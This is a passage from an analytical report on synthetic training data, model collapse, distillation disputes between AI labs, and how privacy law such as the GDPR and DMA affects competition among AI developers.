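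Later work has mostly supported this reply, with conditions. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the 1.645 limit to a large family of standard statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can work even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under certain smoothness assumptions, which they think neural networks mostly satisfy, at least approximately. They also constructed cases in which the first model is excellent but the second, trained on the real data plus the first model's output, can be bad. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) lists other researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays the decline.

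Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Two groups had looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled and then levelled off, but only one called it collapse. Schaeffer, who also worked on the TinyStories experiment, and his colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all deleting the real data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise stresses keeping enough real data in each round.

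A developer with a web archive from before chatbots can therefore avoid general model collapse by keeping that archive in its training data. This is less reassuring for developers who want synthetic data to replace data they never had, because they have no original data to keep.

### Rewriting the web

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied a single round of synthetic data, which is closer to what developers do. They trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web text and generated text. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

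Models trained only on textbooks that another model wrote from scratch did notably worse than models trained on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) comes mainly from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They had small models rewrite web pages in four formats, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on 12 tests, which are low because the trained models are tiny. Training on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset, without any rewriting gave a score of 13.77.

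| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90%, and every mixture beat DCLM, a dataset of ordinary web text. The best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic. Of the sets containing only rewritten text, only the maths problems beat DCLM.

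That is at least double the share that Kang and colleagues recommend, most likely because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts natural text, while Niklaus and colleagues used quizzes, which look a lot like pages rewritten as questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that happens to match the format of a test. Their rewritten text also made models worse at choosing a sensible ending for an everyday story.

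Rewriting can also make poor text useful for training. Models trained on an equal mix of good web pages and rewritten bad ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for models trained on good pages alone. Rewriting also takes little compute. A rewriting model with about a billion parameters was usually as useful as one with 27 billion. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in 612 GPU-days, or about six days on 100 Nvidia H100 chips.

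Larger developers have generated far more synthetic text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset contains about two trillion rephrased tokens, and Arcee's supplier produced about three times as many. A developer that respects opt-outs could easily make up the lost volume this way, but it would still lack any fact published only by the medical sites that opted out.

### Forecasts that public text would run out

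In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers could use up high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected models to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

At the time, training sets were growing fast. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model in early 2023 and 15 trillion for Llama 3 in spring 2024. At that pace, a single model would have used the whole stock by late 2025, but none did, at least among developers that publish their figures. Apertus, released in September 2025, also used 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they use more than 10 trillion.

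Good text became scarce. Niklaus and colleagues describe the supply of web text as levelling off, with trillion-token collections already covering most of the web that crawlers can reach. Villalobos and colleagues had warned that growth might slow unless developers used data more efficiently or found new sources, and developers did both. They filtered more strictly, trained repeatedly on good pages, rewrote others and moved more of the training to tasks with checkable answers. Models kept improving quickly, so the forecast described the supply of text better than it predicted progress.

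### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, stores the answers, and fine-tunes its own model on the pairs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this legitimate and widely used, since laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

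A small amount of synthetic data can be enough to improve a model's reasoning. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning steps written by Google's Gemini. Using a technique that made it reason for longer, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. Qwen had presumably learned most of the necessary mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge.

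In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its restrictions on where people may use the model. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

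In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

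Anthropic's figures are specific, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how those companies used them. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Apertus used for pretraining. That is far too little to pretrain a large model but plenty for post-training. Any influence from Fable 5's answers could hardly have extended beyond the last stages of K3's training, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use five weeks before K3 came out.

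Apart from pressure from the US government, an American laboratory has limited remedies. It can close accounts and sue for breach of contract, though a judgment would be hard to enforce in China. Copyright probably helps little, because US law doesn't protect text without a human author. Anthropic's complaint about blocked users and broken terms closely resembles the one Reddit is pursuing against Anthropic.

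Distillation is the strongest argument against data moats because it may give a rival a cheap substitute for data it can't get. If Claude answers better because people let Anthropic train on their chats, a company that trains on Claude's answers gains some of that benefit without having any users. Taboga therefore argues that the value of proprietary data depends on how well distillation works and what it costs, which nobody has settled. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, and someone had to train that model on real data. Distillation lets more companies benefit from restricted data, but it doesn't show that the data was unnecessary.

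### Reasoning skill and facts about the world

Synthetic data works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. The reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek's R1 cost about $294,000 in computing, according to Taboga, who also notes doubts about some of DeepSeek's cost figures. A company with no private data can afford that.

A program can't determine by reasoning alone whether a village in Slovakia has a pharmacy. Dong and colleagues, who trained Tencent's coding assistant on its users' corrections, argue more broadly that open-ended work has no automatic judge of whether the result met the user's aims, and that generated experience can be no better than the generator's picture of the world. They have an interest in saying so because their method needs user data, but the argument is sound.

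About 40% of the pretraining mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 2024, was text that models had generated, and another 15% was rewritten web pages. Phi-4 scored 56% on a test of graduate-level science, ahead of GPT-4o at 51%. But on SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, it scored 3 and GPT-4o scored 39. Most of that gap probably comes from Phi-4's smaller size, because a Qwen model with the same number of parameters scored only 5. Still, Phi-4's developers concede that generated text can leave a model with a weaker grounding in facts, as Kang and colleagues note.

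### Private conversation, rare illnesses, small languages and news

Any good model can write a plausible chat between two friends, but it will resemble the forums and film scripts the model has read, and a developer without real chats has nothing to compare it with. Apple's system, in which users' devices vote on synthetic emails, provides a comparison for topics and length, but not for how a couple argue about money over three weeks of short messages. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable as generated text spreads.

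How well synthetic data can replace restricted records of rare illnesses depends on whether anyone has published the facts. A model trained on the textbooks and case reports can write thousands of realistic records, which may help a smaller model learn to recognise the symptoms. But suppose a Crohn's drug works badly in people who also have a rare blood disorder, and only the records of 40 patients in six hospitals show it. If the generator wasn't trained on those records, its synthetic records will show such patients responding normally, and adding more of them would make the smaller model more confident of the wrong answer.

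Generated text can do more for small languages, because much of what a model needs to learn is the same in every language. A developer can translate a chemistry textbook into Icelandic and keep nearly all the chemistry. A developer can also produce more training text from the documents that already exist in a language. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes using a model to rephrase each real document many times, while keeping the originals in the training mixture as a separate stream.

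The generator's command of the language limits the quality of synthetic text. If it makes mistakes in Romansh, a model trained on its output will learn them, and the developer will need Romansh speakers to notice. Translated text also keeps the subjects of the original, so a model trained on Icelandic translations might learn a lot about American high schools and little about sheep round-ups. Kang and colleagues found that models did worse on words that were rare or missing in their training text, including ordinary Danish and Turkish words. Apertus became good at Romansh because its developers collected real Romansh text.

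Synthetic data alone can't supply facts about recent events. A model whose training ended in June has no information about who won an October election, so any account it writes will be a guess. A developer can give it a news report and have it produce 20 versions, which helps the next model learn the result. But the developer still has to obtain the report, and the newspaper may refuse. Letting the assistant search the web is usually simpler, where sites allow it.

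### Whether synthetic records escape privacy law

Under the GDPR, a record about an identifiable person is personal data whether a human or a program wrote it. If a model rewrote ania82's forum posts as a tutorial for patients, the nickname would disappear, but details that would let a neighbour recognise her might remain. In that case, the synthetic text would still be her health data.

Records generated from scratch are less likely to describe a real person, unless the generator memorised some of its training data. If a hospital trains a generator on its patient archive and publishes a million invented records, and a few are near copies of real ones, it has disclosed those patients' records. European regulators would probably judge the invented records by much the same anonymity test as they apply to AI models. The hospital also needs a legal ground for training the generator, because training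 uses real records even if the output is harmless.

Even without names, synthetic data can reveal that a particular person was in the original data. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Theresa Stadler and colleagues tested whether an attacker could work this out. They found that synthetic data balanced privacy and usefulness no better than older anonymisation methods, and that people with unusual records remained exposed.

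A hospital could train the generator with differential privacy, and every record it produced would then carry the same privacy guarantee. But the generator would probably omit or misrepresent an illness that only two patients have. Without differential privacy, the synthetic records of that illness might be useful to researchers because they closely resemble the two real patients' records, but this resemblance would also make those patients easy to recognise.

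## Whether privacy rules concentrate AI development

A small developer can generate training data or distil a stronger model, but somebody first had to collect real data, much of it about people. Privacy law affects who can do that. Critics say that strict rules favour the largest companies, and their argument has three premises:

1. Complying with privacy law has fixed costs, which weigh more on small firms.
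2. Large platforms find it easier to get consent, or can rely on data from their own users.
3. Smaller firms depend more on data that they scrape or get from other companies, which the rules restrict most.

If all three conditions hold, strict rules help incumbents keep newcomers out. If compliance cost $2 million in lawyers, paperwork and engineering, it would take up 20% of a $10 million budget but only 0.2% of a $1 billion budget.

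Most of the economic evidence predates generative AI. It comes from websites, apps and ordinary businesses in the years around May 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

### Compliance costs before generative AI

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar American firms, before and after the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of using data by about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

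Small firms therefore paid proportionally more, but data is a small part of what most firms spend. It made up 23% of the combined cost of data and computing, which together were about 12% of a software firm's costs, so data was less than 3% of the total. A 29% rise in its price would increase a software firm's costs by about 0.8%, and a 14% rise by about 0.4%. That gap is too small to drive many firms out of a market.

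However, these estimates leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which are central to the critics' argument. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. The cost grows with the firm, but more slowly than the firm does. At those costs, a small firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 3.4% of it on compliance, while a large firm with $50 billion would spend 0.14%.

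Studies of profits support the same conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites Frey and Presidente's finding that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. The review also notes that company accounts record what privacy law costs but not what it does for people's privacy, so these studies can't show whether the benefits justified the cost.

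Many small firms may avoid the cost by not complying. In interviews for *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), industry experts described large firms paying in full while smaller competitors attracted less attention from regulators. Amazon funded the work, and large companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. If it is right, the cost of full compliance overstates the disadvantage of being small. A small AI developer might attract more attention if its model became popular.

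### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that would have become popular fell almost as sharply as the rest, which suggests that the law's effect wasn't limited to apps nobody wanted.

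Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the time, as it had announced in December 2017. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, stayed about the same size between the first and second quarters of 2018. If the law had made a third of apps unviable, Apple's store should have shrunk too.

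The Oxford objection seriously weakens the one-third figure. It is less of a problem for Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, in which one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The GDPR probably discouraged some small developers, but the Play Store's numbers can't show how many.

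Apps are a reasonable guide to start-ups that build products on someone else's AI model, since both need little money to begin, but a poor guide to training a large model, which costs far more than the privacy paperwork.

### Consent and direct relationships with users

Economists and lawyers expected early on that the GDPR would favour companies that deal directly with the public. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), first written when the law was new, predicted that these companies would gain an advantage over advertising firms that get their data through other companies' websites.

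Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied what happened to those other companies. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertisements, count visitors and host videos, and a visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly. The researchers repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

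They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The table shows changes from the period just before the GDPR.

| | One week after | End of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors per site | 14% fewer | About the same |
| Concentration among all vendors | 17% higher | 0.6% higher |
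| Advertising vendors per site | 24% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | 25% higher | 6% higher |

Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration, which fell by 6% among the remaining vendors. When a website that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues then checked whether consent explained the shift. Concentration rose by 20% among sites that asked visitors for consent and by 17% among sites that didn't. The small difference suggests that websites moved to the big vendors on their own initiative, perhaps because they thought large companies were legally safer or had better products. This evidence gives little support to the claim that large platforms win because people consent more readily. It supports a different explanation for concentration,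 that business customers prefer a large supplier.

Most of the increase disappeared within seven months, but the recovery is hard to interpret. The number of vendors had been growing before the GDPR, so even after returning to its old level, it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until late 2020. Websites may have gone back to their old habits because they weren't punished, in which case the recovery is weak evidence about the effects of a strictly enforced law.

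Customers' caution about privacy law could also favor large AI suppliers. European regulators expect a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and a large supplier can provide extensive documentation. A hospital's lawyers may prefer that to a start-up's assurances, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

The law gives companies an advantage over scrapers when they train on their own users' data. The Cologne court counted Meta's notices and objection form in Meta's favour, and a scraper can't easily offer either. A small forum could make the same legal argument about its members' posts, but it would have far fewer of them.

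### Who depends on scraped data

Large developers scrape the web too. OpenAI and Anthropic own no social network, so limits on scraping affect them directly. Their main advantage over a start-up is that when they lose access to a source, they can pay for a licence or train on their users' chats, while a start-up without money or users can only collect less data.

One reason that might hurt comes from the cloud study, in which Demirer and colleagues found that data and computing are strong complements, so firms can't easily make up for costlier data by buying more computing. That result comes from ordinary business software. AI developers that can pay for the chips are better placed, because they can replace some of the lost data with synthetic data.

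### Studies of AI companies

The best recent evidence on AI concerns product launches. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The study tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data.

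Meta was affected most, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU, even though it had more first-party data from Europeans than OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that privacy rules do not simply reward companies for owning user data. The delays became rarer, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

GovAI studied four large companies, so it can't show whether smaller developers suffered more. It also measured when products reached customers, not whether companies could train them. A delay might even help a European rival, which would have its home market to itself for a few months.

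The delays can hurt small firms that build on those models. The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, reports that six in ten EU and UK start-ups and small firms face delayed access to frontier models. It estimates that delayed models and launches cost each firm an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, regulation had delayed products at nearly 60% of the small European companies the group surveyed, compared with 44% of the American ones.

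The survey relied on companies' own judgments of what had caused a delay, and the group campaigns on their behalf. It also covered all kinds of regulation. Even taken at face value, it suggests that most of the problem isn't specific to Europe, since American firms report delays almost three-quarters as often as European firms.

*AI at Risk in the EU* puts more blame on uneven enforcement. Its example is DeepSeek, which Italy's regulator banned while others only investigated. Start-ups have fewer resources than large companies to deal with regulators that disagree. This is a good argument for consistent enforcement, though it doesn't show how many start-ups have given up because enforcement is uneven.

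Large companies complain as well. In a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, Meta describes product delays, reduced features and services it never launched in Europe. Meta wants looser rules, so its complaints are weak evidence that the rules hurt it badly. But it would be strange for a company to make these complaints if it expected strict privacy law to protect it from competition.

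Market shares would be more direct evidence, but no study seems to have examined whether privacy law has changed AI developers' shares of any market. The argument that it has changed them still relies on evidence from older industries and on reasoning about incentives.

### When privacy rules take data from incumbents

The opposing argument starts from the same observation, that the largest platforms hold the most personal data. A rule against combining or reusing that data restricts them more than it restricts a rival with little to combine. Default encryption likewise takes more potential training data away from the owner of a large messaging service than from a start-up without one.

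Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, used this reasoning against Facebook. In February 2019 it ordered the company to stop requiring users to let it add data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites to their Facebook accounts. The authority saw this requirement as an abuse of a dominant position, because users had no real choice and competitors couldn't assemble comparable profiles.

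Facebook fought the order for more than five years. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider breaches of the GDPR when it examines an abuse of dominance. The court also held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but that the company's dominance matters in judging whether they consented freely. Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, after letting users keep its services separate.

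The Digital Markets Act (DMA) turned a similar restriction into a general consent rule for the largest platforms ("gatekeepers"). Meta responded by letting Europeans either pay for Facebook and Instagram or accept personalised advertising. The Commission decided that this didn't give users a real choice and fined Meta €200 million (Centre for Future Generations, *Enforcement spotlight*, 2025). Meta separately challenged the EDPB's opinion on such "consent or pay" offers. The EU's General Court dismissed that case because the opinion wasn't binding, and Meta's appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Barczentewicz.

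These cases were about advertising. Their effect on AI training is uncertain, because the Cologne court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set doesn't count as combining them. If other courts agree, the rule will restrict Meta's profiles of individuals but barely affect its training data.

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets another part of the DMA too broadly, as a ban on training with non-public data. The provision stops a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete against them. For example, an online marketplace couldn't use sellers' private sales figures to train a system that decides which of their products to copy. The provision doesn't directly cover a consumer's conversation with an assistant.

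A consent requirement also leaves a large platform with a lot of data. If only 20% of Meta's EU users let it combine their data, it would have combined data on about 55 million people, far more than a newcomer with 2 million users would have even if all of them agreed. The rule still narrows the gap in volume, and because extra data usually brings diminishing returns, the remaining difference in quality could be small. But limiting the leader's data gives the newcomer nothing to train on, so the rule helps competition most when the newcomer already has enough data from elsewhere.

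### Computing power and capital

Newcomers face barriers besides access to data. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites the British competition authority and the OECD as saying that a few companies dominate specialised chips, cloud infrastructure and access to leading models. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that the computing needed for a frontier model excludes most organisations. They also list the cost of pretraining, the shortage of good data and competition for skilled staff as barriers. Several of them work for Martian, which routes questions between models, so they have an interest in criticising reliance on a few giant ones.

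Developing a frontier model costs much more than any estimate of privacy compliance. Grogan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million and that companies were already developing models that would cost about $1 billion. Grogan also reports that Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. Anyone who can raise $1 billion for training can afford $2 million for privacy compliance. The fixed cost matters more to a company with a $10 million budget that wants to adapt an existing model, but such a company was never likely to train a frontier model itself.

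The United States has no general federal privacy law, yet only a handful of companies train frontier models there, which suggests that privacy rules are not the main cause of concentration. The comparison is rough because those companies also serve Europeans and have to comply with the GDPR when they do.

Privacy law could also affect concentration by making investors cautious. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied financing between 2014 and 2019, again before the generative AI boom. In European industries that rely heavily on data, the GDPR's introduction led to a 19.2% relative decline in financing rounds that had American investors and no European ones. Fewer American investors also led rounds.

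This is a substantial fall in one kind of investment, but Europe's shortage of capital is much larger. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture capital over the past decade at 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Even if the GDPR had cut all European venture capital by 19.2%, reversing the cut would raise the EU's figure only to about 0.25% of GDP. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who considers it too simple to blame Europe's innovation gap on the GDPR or the DMA.

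### Open models

A small company that can download a finished model doesn't need to collect a pretraining dataset. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by August 2026. Many of these probably have few users, but the number shows how cheaply people can build on someone else's work. Smaller developers, such as Moonshot and the Swiss team behind Apertus, have also published their own models.

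Access to open models still depends on the companies that can afford to train them, and those companies can stop releasing them. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models for years, but did not publish those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. Privacy law may make publishing riskier, because a regulator might object to the training data after people have downloaded the model. If this risk discourages companies from releasing open models, strict rules could harm small firms that never handle the training data.

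Governments can also subsidise computing. The EU's AI Factories give companies and researchers access to publicly supported infrastructure. In a theoretical model by Xu and colleagues, subsidies for using commercial models can leave customers paying more, because under some conditions the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

### Sharing search data

Regulators could also make a leading company share its data. The DMA requires Google to give rival search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this, including whether companies that run AI chatbots qualify for the data.

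In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results with qualified competitors, but not its advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026. A competitor can use the index to learn which pages exist and the interaction data to help decide which ones answer a question.

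The privacy objection is that searches can identify people even without their names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, partly through her searches about her town and people who shared her surname.

One option is for Google to share only searches that many people have typed. If the minimum were 30 people, "Crohn's disease symptoms" would be shared, but "stoma nurse" followed by the name of ania82's small town would not. This protects her, but it also removes the unusual searches that a small search engine most needs help with. DuckDuckGo, one of Google's smaller rivals, complained in 2024 that Google's proposed dataset would leave out about 99% of searches. A lower minimum helps competitors but protects users less,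 so a regulator cannot fully achieve both aims.

AI assistant conversations would be even harder to share. A single chat may reveal someone's job, family problems and diagnosis. Almost every chat is also unique, so releasing only text that a minimum number of users had entered would remove nearly everything.

### Public datasets

A public dataset can spread the fixed cost of compliance across developers. If 50 developers each spend $2 million removing personal details from similar web pages, they spend $100 million in total. One public body could do the work once and publish the result, though each developer would still be responsible under the GDPR for its own use of the data.

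In 2025 researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. This shows that a small group can train a competent model without private data, but those Llama models date from 2023.

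An open licence settles copyright, but the text may still contain personal data. Publishing one clean copy makes it easier to object, because ania82 could write to a single organisation. But if that organisation misses some personal data, every developer receives it, and deleting her posts from the official version doesn't delete them from copies already downloaded. The secure environments that the EU plans for hospital records would protect patients much better, but a developer might not be able to take a trained model out of them.

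### Lighter rules for small firms

Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small firms directly. The GDPR already excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, and in May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the limit to 750. India's government can designate large or risky data users for extra duties, including independent audits, and can exempt start-ups from some ordinary duties.

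Decarolis and Firullo suggest a simple certificate for low-risk businesses, and regulatory sandboxes in which companies test AI training under a regulator's supervision. The experts they interviewed preferred to keep the same rules for everyone and adapt enforcement to help firms comply. Certificates would also address the problem Johnson and colleagues found, because they would give customers worried about legal risk a reason to trust small suppliers.

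The main privacy objection to lighter rules for small companies is that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Clearview AI was a small start-up when it copied billions of photographs of faces. A company with 20 employees could scrape the entire Polish bowel-disease forum and publish a model that reveals who has which illness. A threshold based on the amount and sensitivity of the data would match the risk better than one based on staff numbers, but small companies training on health records would then face the full cost of compliance again.
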